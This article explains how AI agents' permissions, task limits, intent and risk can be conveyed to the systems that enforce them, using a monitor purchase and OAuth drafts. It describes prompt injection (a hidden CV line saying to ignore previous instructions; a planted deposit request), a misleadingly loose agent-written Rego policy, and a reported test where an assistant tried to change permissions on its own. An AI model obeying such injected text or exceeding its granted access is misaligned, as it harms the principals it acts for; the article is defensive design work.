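# How AI agents convey their permissions, task scope and risk to the systems that enforce them

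## What an agent has to tell the systems that check it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools or services. It might book a flight, edit a shared document or place an order. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from traditional software, which cannot adapt to under-specified instructions. Because of these differences, an airline or bank deciding whether to allow an agent's request can no longer assume that a person chose the action or that a programmer fixed it in advance.

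Access control, the part of computer security that deals with such decisions, has mature tools for people and conventional programs, but how well those tools will work for agents is unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how an agent might prove it has authority for a specific action and convey the intent of its actions. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October 2026 NIST followed it with ten design tenets that, by its own account, current standards do not fully meet. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when such work begins,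 according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members build login systems, likewise told NIST in a submission that people and agents expect fine-grained results from an identity layer that is still maturing.

### One order, from the model to the purchasing system

For example, an office manager might ask an agent to buy 40 monitors for at most $300 each and $12,000 in total, from either of two approved suppliers, by Friday at 17:00. The manager is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The company is arguably a principal too, because it pays and because the manager can only pass on authority that the company gave her. To complete the purchase, the agent has to deal with the company's purchasing system, a supplier's sales agent, a freight agent and a payment service. The manager hasn't specified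 whether the $12,000 includes freight. If it does, the agent must find a unit price below $300, because 40 monitors at $300 each would use the whole budget.

Suppose the agent finds suitable monitors at $289. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that specifies an operation and its details, in this case an order for 40 units from the first supplier for $11,560. The call has no effect outside the model until the harness acts on it. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that executes its tool calls and holds its credentials. It turns the text into a request, attaches an access token and sends both to the purchasing system.

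An access token is a credential that shows what its holder may do. The harness obtained it from an authorization server, which issues tokens after checking what it may grant. These roles come from OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) give the typical example of a user who lets a calendar service read her itinerary from an airline. They propose extending this pattern to agents with a delegation token that the user signs and that refers to both her identity and the agent's.

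A token contains claims, which are named statements such as who the user is. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) gives a sample similar to the monitor order. One claim names the user, Alice, and another names the agent that acts for her. A scope claim covers stock trading in general, and a further claim records the transaction itself, an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. The token is valid for five minutes. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force that lapses after six months at most. Version 03 dates from October 2026 and expires on 4 May 2027. It is an individual submission, not the product of a working group.

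The monitor order goes to an enforcement point, the component that lets an action through or blocks it. The enforcement point verifies the token and passes the facts to a decision point, which checks whether the company's policy allows this agent, acting for this manager, to raise an order of this size with this supplier. If it does, the purchasing system creates the order. Otherwise, the harness receives a refusal and returns it to the model as text.

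### Why the manager's login does not settle the matter

The fastest way to get such an agent working is to give it the manager's own username and password. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes this as a common pattern and objects that it destroys accountability, because the receiving service may be unable to tell the agent from the person. Sharing the login also gives the agent more access than it needs to order the monitors, since the manager's account may let her add suppliers, approve invoices and order furniture for other floors.

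South and colleagues separate authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorization, which determines what that person or program may do. A login only authenticates the user. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, a developer of enterprise AI products, gives the example of a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks a company assistant for view access to a dashboard. She has signed in and said what she wants, but neither determines what the assistant may do for her.

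His article begins with a real test in which a tester mentioned to an assistant that the dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was tomorrow. The assistant was supposed to file an access request, but it tried to change the permissions directly, although nobody had told it to. If it had been running on a shared administrator account, the change would presumably have gone through, and the log would have shown a routine grant by an administrator. This is one developer's anecdote, but NIST describes the same tendency more generally, saying that agents pursue a goal along several paths and, with broad access, may use unexpected tools or data and cause damage, up to deleting entire datasets.

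FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that when an agent works through an employee's credentials, the log may show investigators that her account reached a system, but not whether she acted, the agent acted for her, or the agent took an unexpected route. It gives the example of an acquisition specialist who can reach several document repositories. An agent that summarises documents in one of them may need read access to a single dataset, but does not need to modify records or query unrelated systems.

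A stronger login does not solve this problem. Dominic Forrest of iProov, an identity company, described agents that can prove they were authenticated with a valid passkey (a cryptographic replacement for a password) even though nobody has verified their specific intent, as Biometric Update reported from the conference where Galluzzo spoke. iProov has a commercial interest in the question, but the reasoning is sound, because proof that the manager signed in on Monday does not show that she wants what the agent orders on Wednesday.

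### Permission, task scope, declared intent and risk flag

Beyond identity, the systems that check an agent can use four kinds of information.

| Kind | What it is | In the monitor order |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | An action that someone with authority has allowed the agent to take | The agent may raise purchase orders for office equipment |
| Task scope | The limits that one assigned task sets on actions, resources, amounts and time | 40 monitors, $300 each, $12,000 in total, two suppliers, Friday at 17:00 |
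| Declared intent | A statement of what a request should achieve | The order replaces worn-out screens on the third floor |
| Risk flag | A machine-readable warning about an action | Nobody can reverse the payment once it has gone out |

An agent can have permission for an action that lies outside its task. Suppose it orders 60 monitors on clearance at $200 each. The supplier is on the list, the unit price is well under $300, the total is exactly $12,000 and it is only Wednesday. A purchasing system that checks only the agent's permission and the budget will accept the order, even though the manager asked for 40 monitors. An action can also fit the task but lack permission. If the finance department suspends one of the two suppliers on Wednesday, an order placed there on Thursday still fits the manager's instruction, but the company no longer permits it. A task can narrow what the company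 allows but cannot widen it, so the decision point needs to know both the task and the company's current permissions.

The token in Raut's sample carries a broad permission to trade stocks and the details of the current order. No claim separately records what Alice asked for, so a server could not tell from the token alone whether she wanted 100 shares or 10. Vuppala's advice in Biometric Update is to "delegate a task, not a role". In his design, Emily's confirmation creates a record of the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. The record expires if the agent does not use it. The receiving system compares the submission with the record and accepts a match once. A different dashboard or a higher access level requires a new confirmation.

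Terms vary between works. South and colleagues use "task scoping" more narrowly, for the actions or workflows that an agent may perform, and "resource scoping" for the data, tools and interfaces that it may use or modify. The monitor task sets both kinds of limit. South and colleagues consider resources a more reliable basis for enforcement, because an administrator can list resources but can hardly list every step of an open-ended task. They would therefore base enforcement on structured, machine-readable rules about resources.

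Declared intent gives the purpose of a request, which permissions and task scope leave out. South and colleagues suggest that a summary of the agent's goal could help a service guide the agent to the right functions. A stated purpose can also expose a request that doesn't fit it, such as an order for 40 graphics cards when the purpose is to replace worn-out screens. But stating a purpose doesn't give an agent authority. The assistant in Vuppala's test tried to change permissions to get a colleague into a dashboard before a deadline, and truthfully stating that purpose would not have made the attempt more legitimate.

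A risk flag describes the action itself, regardless of the reason for it. A purchase order that the company can cancel until dispatch should be treated differently from a transfer that nobody can recall, even when both are within the task. The flag gives the decision point a reason to require a further step, such as the manager's confirmation, but does not itself forbid the action. South and colleagues describe a similar process for borderline or high-risk operations, and acknowledge that it is hard to determine which operations qualify. Users who get too many prompts approve them without reading, but too few prompts let a critical operation through unchecked.

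They also give a hypothetical case in which a system isn't warned about an agent's own limits. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as having a physician's full capabilities and opens all the patient records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so its diagnosis leaves out the video, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat at the end. If the credentials had stated that the agent could process only text, the portal could have requested a human review of the video.

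### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

This information isn't worth much if an outsider can rewrite it, and agents read a lot of text written by outsiders. In a prompt injection attack, text from an untrusted source works on the model as if it were an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which he wrote for the Centre in December 2025. The developers of recruitment software put their instruction to score whether a CV meets the requirements in the same prompt as the candidate's CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may comply.

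Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they predict each token, a small unit of text, from all the text so far, with no internal boundary between instructions and data. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Engineers solved that with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed in this way. Developers can mark outside content as data, train models to prioritise genuine instructions, or try to detect attacks. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but don't remove the weakness.

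In the monitor order, the danger might be a line in the quotation from the supplier's sales agent saying that new buyers must first pay a $2,000 deposit into a separate account. If the model treats the line as a step in its task, it produces a payment call. The harness attaches the agent's token, and the payment service verifies that the token is genuine. Nobody has stolen a credential or forged a signature. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a component with real authority that someone tricks into using it for the wrong party.

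David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so he puts more weight on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary non-AI code that limits what the system can do, than on keeping malicious text away from the model. He also passes on a rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The CV software could follow this rule easily. The rule is harder to apply to a purchasing agent, which has to read a supplier's quotation and later pay that supplier, because no company would let a supplier operate its payment account. Applied strictly, the rule would force the company to use separate components for reading quotations and making payments.

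Chan and colleagues draw a comparison with road safety, where driver training works alongside traffic lights and speed cameras. Training a model to resist manipulation corresponds to the driver training. According to Biometric Update's summary, NIST's tenets also combine several controls against the confused deputy: delegation, least privilege (no more access than the job requires), deterministic access decisions, and a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try. That separation also applies when there is no attacker. In Vuppala's test, an eager assistant was working to a deadline, and a filter for hostile instructions would have found nothing because there was no malicious text. He concludes in Biometric Update that the application should refuse such a call whether the agent made it because of time pressure, a deceptive document or its own reasoning.

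### Two things that go by the name "in-band"

Facts about an order can reach the purchasing system in two ways. An embedded signal, such as the claims in an access token, travels in the same request as the action it describes. A separate control channel is a connection outside the request that a system uses to send or look up information about the request. For instance, when the purchasing system receives the order, it might query a company register for the limits of the manager's task. Raut's draft uses both methods. The token carries the identities of the user and the agent, while a server that needs facts that can change, such as the agent's software version or security status, looks them up in a separate store.

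Embedded signals, which engineers also call "in-band", are of two kinds that offer very different protection. One is a signed field that the harness attaches to the request and the model neither reads nor writes. If the authorization server has signed a token with a $12,000 limit, any change to the figure invalidates the signature, and the purchasing system can reject the request. Raut's draft would make this separation compulsory. The token exchange must happen in the "infrastructure layer", roughly the harness, and the model must have no tool that triggers it. Credentials must never appear in the model's prompt or output. The draft gives prompt injection as the reason. A line in a quotation can change what the model proposes but not what the token permits. However, a token that allowed payments in general would still let the $2,000 deposit through.

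Permissions, limits and warnings can also be conveyed as text that the model reads or writes. Examples are the manager's budget, if she merely typed it into the prompt, a message in which the agent assures the supplier's sales agent that it may spend $12,000, and a sentence in a tool's description warning that payments are final. South and colleagues consider a user who puts her card details in the model's context and tells it to keep to a budget when it buys a flight. The budget then holds only while the model behaves reliably and nobody manipulates it. They would prefer a booking service that stores the card and enforces an explicit spending limit. Communication between two agents depends on both models, since the sender's model may write something false and the receiver's model may act on it.

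If a harness copies model text into a structured field, the text can be mistaken for a verified fact. Suppose the model writes that finance has approved an urgent replacement, and the harness puts that sentence into a signed claim. The signature shows who signed the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether finance approved anything. Raut's draft therefore bars the direct use of model output in token requests unless the infrastructure layer has validated and approved it. Under the draft, a harness may also supply a session identifier to help engineers find the right log when something goes wrong, but servers must not base an access decision on it, because the harness asserts the value itself.

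## Writing permissions and task scope so that a machine can check them

A signature protects only the limits that a token contains, and OAuth's usual way of stating limits is too coarse for the monitor order. OAuth services normally use scopes, which are short strings such as `orders:write` that each service defines in advance. If the authorization server grants the harness's request for this scope, the purchasing system accepts any order from the agent. The agent could buy 40 monitors, 60 monitors or 40 graphics cards, from any supplier, until the token expires.

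A scope is a fixed label with no fields for values, so to define a narrower one the company would have to invent something like `orders:write:monitors-40-max300-total12000` for this one order and program the purchasing system to interpret it. Next week's order for chairs would need another label. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization*, trace the problem to an assumption that developers know at design time what a client will do. An agent asked to find and buy a laptop decides along the way whether to compare prices, look for coupons or change the shipping option. A broad scope gives the agent more power than it needs, while a narrow one keeps interrupting the task.

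### The order as a structured request

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension that became RFC 9396 in May 2023, allows a structured object in place of the label. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a parameter called `authorization_details` for fine-grained authorization data. For the monitor order, the harness might send this:

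```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "purchase_order",
  "locations": ["https://purchasing.example.com/orders"],
  "actions": ["create"],
  "item": "monitor",
  "max_quantity": 40,
  "currency": "USD",
  "max_unit_price": "300.00",
  "max_total": "12000.00",
  "total_includes_freight": true,
  "suppliers": ["V-1041", "V-2260"],
  "order_before": "2026-11-13T17:00:00-05:00"
}]
```

The `type` field names the kind of permission and determines what the other fields mean. `locations` gives the address of the system where the permission applies, and `actions` lists what the agent may do there, so this object doesn't let the agent cancel an order or approve an invoice. Many types use these fields, as well as `datatypes`, which describes kinds of data, and `identifier`, which specifies a particular existing resource. This object doesn't need the last two, because the monitor order doesn't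 exist yet.

The company would define the remaining fields itself. `item` rules out the graphics cards, and `max_quantity` rules out the 60 monitors on clearance. `max_unit_price` and `max_total` hold the manager's two price limits, and `currency` specifies US dollars for both. `suppliers` lists account numbers from the company's register because a name could match more than one firm. `order_before` adds a date and an offset from universal time to "Friday at 17:00" so that it identifies a single instant.

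The manager didn't say whether the $12,000 includes freight, but the purchasing system has to compare a specific sum with it. Whoever fills in `total_includes_freight` therefore has to ask her or guess.

RFC 9396 did not set up a central registry of types, as McGuinness notes in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (2026). The type `purchase_order` is therefore defined only by the company's documentation, and a supplier's system that doesn't recognise the type can't check it. The company's own purchasing system can compare an order's price, supplier and time with the token, but to apply the limits on quantity and total spending, it also needs a record of what the agent has already bought.

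### From the manager's sentence to a rule

An office manager is unlikely to write JSON, the text format of the object above. South and colleagues propose that a language model draft the rule from her instructions, she review it, and ordinary software enforce it. In their terms, the address and the two supplier accounts fall under resource scoping, and creating an order falls under task scoping.

The two kinds of scoping overlap. An agent that can't reach the payment service can't pay anyone, and a well-designed agent with a narrow task won't open resources it doesn't need. South and colleagues treat resource rules as a safeguard that still works when someone tricks the model. But resource rules that allow the company's agent to order 40 monitors also allow it to order 60, because both orders use the same resources. The company therefore also needs limits on the details of a permitted action,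 such as the quantity and price.

Structured rules have drawbacks too. South and colleagues mention that such rules can become long and complex and often work in only one environment. Plain language is easier to write and can express nuance, but a phrase such as "sensitive data" may mean different things in different contexts. In the monitor order, "approved suppliers" could mean the suppliers on the company's list when the manager gave the instruction or when the agent orders. South and colleagues conclude that natural language isn't reliable enough to serve as a policy on its own.

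In their example of the combined process, a user writes that the agent may read and write to directories about "projectAlpha" but may not access the financial folders. The model translates this into a formal policy that lists the projectAlpha resources and denies access to a folder called "financials2023". The user then reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it. A reviewer would need to check whether the policy also blocks a folder created later, such as "financials2024". The agent can't read the new folder if the policy blocks everything it doesn't explicitly allow, but it can if the policy allows the whole project directory except "financials2023".

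South and colleagues do not assess how often models get such translations right, leaving that to future work. As examples of the technique, they cite Subramaniam and Krishnan, who generate access restrictions for PostgreSQL databases, and Jayasundara and colleagues, who use retrieval to help generate policies in JSON. An overall accuracy figure would not be enough to judge a translator for purchasing, because its errors can have very different consequences. If a rule is too strict, the purchasing system rejects a legitimate order and somebody notices, but a rule that is too loose has no visible effect until the agent or an attacker uses the gap. A useful test would count these errors separately and include incomplete instructions, such as the one about freight, to check whether the model responds with a question or a guessed rule.

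### Who writes the rule

Three Internet-Drafts from 2026, all individual submissions, go further than a list of fields. *Policy, Lifecycle, and Intent Extensions for OAuth Rich Authorization Requests* (Chen and Su, 2026) starts with the user's goal. Liu and colleagues put executable rules in the request, and McGuinness has the authorization server derive permissions from a description of the task.

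| Draft | Version and expiry date | Who writes the rule | Who approves it | What the purchasing system must understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Su | 01, April 2026; 24 October 2026 | The client states a goal and limits, then requests specific permissions | The user approves the goal; the authorization server approves the later permissions | The specific permissions, and a live validity check if the token depends on a task |
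| Liu and colleagues | 00, June 2026; 11 December 2026 | The client writes a policy in Rego | The authorization server, with the user's consent where company rules require it | Rego, through a policy engine |
| McGuinness | 00, July 2026; 7 January 2027 | The authorization server derives permissions from the task | The user or another accountable person | The permissions and every constraint attached to them |

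### Approving the goal first

Chen and Su add a RAR type called `intent_request`. Its `intent` field contains a sentence for the consent screen, such as "Replace the worn-out screens on the third floor" for the monitor order. An optional `constraints` object contains limits that software can read. Their own example is a business trip to Paris for a meeting, in economy class with a budget of 2,000 euros.

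If the manager agrees, the authorization server issues a token that represents the goal. This token may have little use by itself. When the agent has found suitable monitors, the harness exchanges the token for one that grants a specific permission, such as placing one order for 40 units at $289. The manager doesn't have to foresee each step, and the agent doesn't hold permissions for steps it never reaches.

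The authorization server, however, has to decide whether each new permission is "a legitimate and safe decomposition" of the goal. An order for monitors clearly qualifies. Wall mounts, longer cables and an installer's visit are harder to judge, since all of them could help replace the screens. Chen and Su require a strict policy engine that treats the original constraints as firm boundaries, but they don't specify how it should make these decisions. They also leave constraints such as `max_budget` for the server or the industry using them to define. They acknowledge that a client could use a vague goal to collect excessive or unrelated permissions.

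Two other fields can accompany any RAR type. `policy_context` lets the client request a minimum level of assurance, which might require the manager to confirm a payment with a second login factor. This is meant to keep a server from evaluating a payment under rules written for a harmless request. `lifecycle_binding` ends the permission when an outside system reports that the task has finished. The first version of the draft, *Policy and Lifecycle Extensions for OAuth Rich Authorization Requests* (February 2026), proposed only these two fields, and the April version added the goal.

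### Sending the rule as code

Under the proposal from Liu and colleagues, the client sends a small policy in Rego, the language of a policy engine called Open Policy Agent. A policy for the monitor order could look like this:

```rego
package agent

default allow = false

allow if {
  input.action == "create_order"
  input.item == "monitor"
  input.quantity <= 40
  input.unit_price <= 300
  input.order_total <= 12000
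  input.supplier in {"V-1041", "V-2260"}
  time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns("2026-11-13T17:00:00-05:00")
}
```

When an order arrives, the purchasing system passes its details to the policy engine as `input`. The engine allows the order only if every line inside the braces is true. The signed token can include the policy alongside the ordinary `actions` and `locations` fields. Code can also express conditions that the company didn't anticipate when it designed its fields. For example, the manager could allow $320 per monitor if the supplier delivers within two days.

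But code makes it harder to know what anyone has approved. The authorization server must check that the policy is valid Rego, contains the rule to evaluate and avoids dangerous operations, such as calls to outside web addresses. It also compares the declared actions and locations with the client's registered permissions, but it doesn't have to work out everything the policy would allow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no procedure can determine, for every pair of Rego policies, whether one stays within the limits of the other.

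They also warn that a malicious agent could write a policy that looks strict but leaves a gap. Suppose the quantity line said `not input.quantity > 40`, which looks equivalent to the original. If the purchasing system calls the field `qty`, `input.quantity` has no value. Rego then can't evaluate the comparison, and `not` treats that as satisfied, so the line passes for an order of any size. The original line would fail in the same situation, and the engine would block the order.

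The authorization server may ask the manager to consent to the policy, but few office managers can read Rego. Somebody would have to explain the rule to her in plain language, and she would in effect be approving the explanation. The purchasing system must also give the policy engine the right facts. If it copied the unit price from the agent's message without checking the supplier's quotation, the policy engine would be testing a number that the agent could get wrong.

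Liu and colleagues also define an error message that lists the constraints a new authorization request must meet. After a refusal, the agent can request broader authorization, choose a more modest action or ask a person. Liu and colleagues recommend the more modest action for minor violations. For the clearance offer, the agent would buy 40 of the 60 monitors. A dishonest service could use this message to make an agent request excessive permissions, so the harness should check the proposed constraints before it sends a new request.

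Another draft, the *Cedar Profile for OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, takes a similar approach using the Cedar policy language. McGuinness's draft also allows Cedar policies, but the authorization server must pass them on exactly as approved. The Cedar profile has no rule for checking that a changed policy stays within the limits of the original.

### Deriving permissions from an approved task

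In McGuinness's design, the authorization server writes the permissions. The harness submits a structured description of the task, with a goal, the systems the agent needs, an expiry time and, optionally, limits in plain language. The server derives specific permissions from this description under the company's policy and presents them for approval to the manager or someone authorized to approve on her behalf. It then records the approved task and permissions as a "Mission", and each token for the task carries some or all of those permissions.

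The description doesn't grant anything. The server must treat it as untrusted input, because a model may have written it and McGuinness doesn't specify how the client produces it. To conform to the draft, a consent screen must therefore show the derived permissions, not just the goal, and visibly separate them from the client's text. Otherwise, a harness could submit the goal "Buy monitors, limited to one order", and the manager might mistake the last four words for a limit that the server enforces.

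Two authorization servers may derive different permissions from the same description. McGuinness regards this as intended, since companies already grant different access for the same request. The process should still be open to review. If the client includes a detailed proposal and the server only narrows it, the same proposal and the same version of the company's policy must always produce the same permissions, so an auditor can repeat the calculation. If a model generates permissions from free text, the server can't guarantee the same result each time, so it should disclose that and keep a record of the inputs. The draft recommends narrowing a detailed proposal when products from different vendors must work together.

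The draft also gives different systems a small shared vocabulary for constraints. It covers the amount of a single action, the earliest and latest issue dates for a resource such as an invoice, the customer whose data the agent may use, and the internet domain of a recipient. It doesn't include quantity, unit price or a list of suppliers. The company could add these under its own names, but outside systems wouldn't be able to interpret them.

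If a purchasing system supports the draft but can't interpret one of the constraints, it must refuse the request. An older system that reads only scopes would ignore the constraints, and the agent would again have something close to `orders:write`. Under the draft, the server can tighten the permissions after approval but can't widen them. If the manager decided to take the 60 monitors after all, someone would have to approve a new Mission.

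### How a $12,000 total becomes $12,000 per order

Suppose a model reads the manager's message and proposes a permission to create orders with a `max_amount` of 12,000 US dollars. The number and currency are right, but McGuinness defines `max_amount` as a limit on each action. On Wednesday the agent orders 40 monitors at $289 from the first supplier, for $11,560. On Thursday the supplier announces a six-week delay, so the agent orders another 40 at $295 from the second supplier, for $11,800, and tries to cancel the first order. The purchasing system accepts both orders because each is below $12,000. If the cancellation fails, the company owes $23,360.

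The Rego policy above has the same mistake. Its quantity and total lines check one order at a time, so it would also accept both purchases. A sample policy from Liu and colleagues allows purchases up to $50 and likewise doesn't limit how many the agent makes.

The manager could catch the error in the review step that South and colleagues propose, or on the consent screen in McGuinness's design, if the wording makes clear what the agent is allowed to do. "Spending limit: $12,000" would look correct to her, but "Any number of orders up to $12,000 each, until Friday at 17:00" would show her what is wrong. McGuinness requires the server to present permissions in terms people can understand, and recommends making clear which limits the company's systems enforce.

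The company shouldn't rely on the manager's attention alone. Before showing her the rule, it could test the rule on a few invented orders. The purchasing system should accept an order for 40 monitors at $289 each and refuse one for 41 at the same price. After accepting the first order, it should refuse a second order for 40. The last test would expose the error even if the consent screen were unclear.

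The company can't correct the rule just by changing a number, because McGuinness's main draft has no way to limit total spending. It can limit how many times the authorization server issues tokens for a task, but the agent could place several orders with one token. An experimental companion draft adds cumulative limits and the metering to enforce them. For a simple purchase, the company could instead allow a single order, much as Vuppala's dashboard assistant may submit a single access request. That would not work if one supplier had only 25 monitors and the agent had to buy the other 15 elsewhere.

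In that case, the purchasing system needs a running total. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) explains that a signed token alone can't enforce a shared budget when several copies of a service handle requests. Two copies could each accept an $11,000 order if neither has a record of the other's. Retries cause a similar problem. If the connection drops after the harness sends an order, the harness may have no record of whether the purchase went through, and a retry could buy another 40 monitors. The draft, version 06 from September 2026, comes from a company working on such controls and expires on 13 March 2027.

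A shared running total would show that only $440 of the budget remained after the first order. The purchasing system would then refuse a $600 freight charge if `total_includes_freight` were true, but accept it if the field were false. The consent screen therefore needs to show that field too, especially if the model filled it in without asking the manager.

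## Deciding whose word on intent and risk to accept

When a model fills in `total_includes_freight` without asking the manager, the purchasing system can check the order against the field, but it can't distinguish the model's guess from a manager's decision because the field doesn't show who supplied the value. The same problem affects a statement of purpose or a warning that a payment is final. Before relying on such a statement, a decision point needs to establish where it came from and what information its source had access to.

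### Five sources for one statement

Suppose the purchasing system receives a statement that the manager wants 40 monitors and that her $12,000 includes freight. The statement could come from any of five sources.

| Source | What the purchasing system can establish | How the statement can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The principal signs it | Someone with the manager's key approved this exact text | She misread it, somebody stole her key, or she had no authority to commit the company |
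| The authorization server issues it in a token | The server granted these limits | The server showed her a misleading summary, applied the wrong policy or fell to an attacker |
| The harness attests it, meaning that it vouches for it with its own key | This software sent this call | An attacker controls the harness, or the harness copied the value from the model |
| The model declares it | The model produced this text | The model misunderstood her, made it up or repeated an attacker's words |
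| A monitor infers it from the agent's behaviour | The behaviour fits the monitor's picture of the task | The picture is wrong, or the attacker fooled the monitor too |

This ranking works for questions about what the manager wants, because only she knows whether she meant to include freight. It works less well for risk. The payment service is a better source than she is on whether a transfer can be recalled, so her signature on a statement that the payment is reversible would add nothing.

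The monitor ranks last because it has to infer what someone else wants, although it may have the advantage of not having read the supplier's quotation. A sensible rule is that statements from the model or the monitor can add restrictions but never lift them. The company loses little by asking the manager when either one flags an order as wrong. An order should still have to pass the limits in the token even if both report that it looks fine.

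A signature doesn't show that a statement is true or that the signer understood it. A July 2026 draft on signed receipts for agent actions, posted at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), therefore reports the integrity of a signature separately from the signer's authority and from what it calls external truth. For the monitor order, software can check the signature by itself, but it has to consult the finance department's records to find out whether the manager may commit the company to $12,000. Someone has to inspect the screens on the third floor to find out whether they are worn out.

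### From a signed proposal to an authorization

A model's interpretation of a request can become more reliable if the right parties confirm it. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, describes a procedure for doing this. Version 02, dated March 2026, had an expiry date of 17 September 2026. In the draft's example, a user asks an agent to add "something cheap" to her shopping cart on the night of 11 November.

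1. The model interprets the request, and the agent's software writes a Rego policy that allows transactions of up to $50.
2. The software signs a proposal that contains the policy, a credential for the user and a credential for the running agent. It sends the proposal straight to the authorization server.
3. The server validates the proposal and returns a reference to it.
4. The agent redirects the user, with that reference, to a consent page that the server controls. The page offers to add items under $50 to her cart during the 11 November promotion, until 23:59.
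5. If she approves, the server registers the policy and issues a token that refers to it. The token also contains a signed record of her confirmation.
6. The shop verifies the token, applies the policy and either carries out the action or denies it.

The signature in step 2 belongs to the agent's software, so it identifies who made the proposal but doesn't show what the user meant. She approves the proposal in step 5, on a page that the agent can't alter. Liu and colleagues treat the agent's software, including its signing code, as trusted and the language model as untrusted. If an attacker takes over the software, the procedure loses much of its value.

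In the draft's sample, the sentence the user approves doesn't match the policy the shop enforces. The sentence on the consent page refers to adding items to a cart, but the one-line policy tests only whether a transaction is at most $50. Under that policy alone, the agent could buy something outright. A transaction of exactly $50 would also pass, although the limit on the page is "under $50". The sample is only an illustration, but a real server would need a procedure for producing the sentence from the policy, and the draft doesn't provide one.

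The proposal also leaves out the user's original words. The agent may add a reference to them, such as an identifier or a hash (a short fingerprint of the text), but doesn't have to. Without the original words, the server can't check whether $50 is a fair reading of "cheap". Times are just as open to interpretation. The sample permission runs until 23:59, but elsewhere the draft gives midnight to 06:00 as a possible meaning of "night".

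### What a record of consent proves

The confirmation record has since become a separate proposal. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a type for Rich Authorization Requests, so it can accompany permissions in other formats. Version 01 dates from June 2026 and expires on 25 December 2026. The harness includes an almost empty `authorization_evidence` object in its request. After the user responds, the authorization server fills in the exact text it displayed, what the user did and when, and signs the result.

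A purchasing system that receives this record should read it as well as verify the signature, because the signature can be equally valid whatever the record gives as the user's action. The suggested values include a fingerprint or face check, a hardware key, a button click and `implicit_consent`. Another field grades how far the request was interpreted: "none" for exact parameters, "low" for filling in a default quantity, "medium" for reading "cheap" as $50, and "high" for a goal that the agent turned into a plan. The signature on the record doesn't cover this grade, but the signature on the surrounding token does.

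Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that the server's signature proves that the server recorded a confirmation but doesn't independently prove that the user consented. A compromised server could fabricate the whole record, since it controls both the consent page and the signing key. The purchasing system can't check the displayed text either, because it never received the page. For stronger proof, Liu and colleagues recommend adding a signature from the user's side or an independent audit.

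The record's signature also does not cover the permissions that the server granted. Without the rest of the token, the record can show what the manager read, but not which rule the server attached to it, so an auditor should keep the whole token. The record is still useful in a dispute. If the consent page said "Spending limit: $12,000" and the agent placed two orders of nearly that size, the record would show that the manager had approved ambiguous wording, and the company would know to fix the page.

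### Signed mandates for the monitor order

Payments have the most developed scheme in which users can sign for themselves. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and has given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes passkeys. The alliance announced the transfer on 28 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing the payment specifications.

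AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the current version, 0.2. The protocol is built on mandates, signed records of what a user has authorized. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and the merchant verifies it. A Payment Mandate covers how the agent pays. The provider of the payment credential verifies it, as do the card network and the merchant's payment processor if they are involved. Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate is tied to one finished checkout. Older articles may use the names Intent, Cart and Payment mandate, which FARIGATE, a vendor that implements the protocol, traces to version 0.1.

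If the office manager wanted to approve the final order herself, she could sign closed mandates at that point. She wants the agent to finish without her, so it needs open ones. The open Checkout Mandate might look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {
      "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
      "allowed": [
        {"id": "V-1041", "name": "First Supplier"},
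        {"id": "V-2260", "name": "Second Supplier"}
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [{
        "id": "monitors",
        "acceptable_items": [
          {"id": "MON-27A", "title": "27-inch monitor, model A"},
          {"id": "MON-27B", "title": "27-inch monitor, model B"}
        ],
        "quantity": 40
      }]
    }
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "...", "y": "..."}},
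  "exp": 1794607200
}
```

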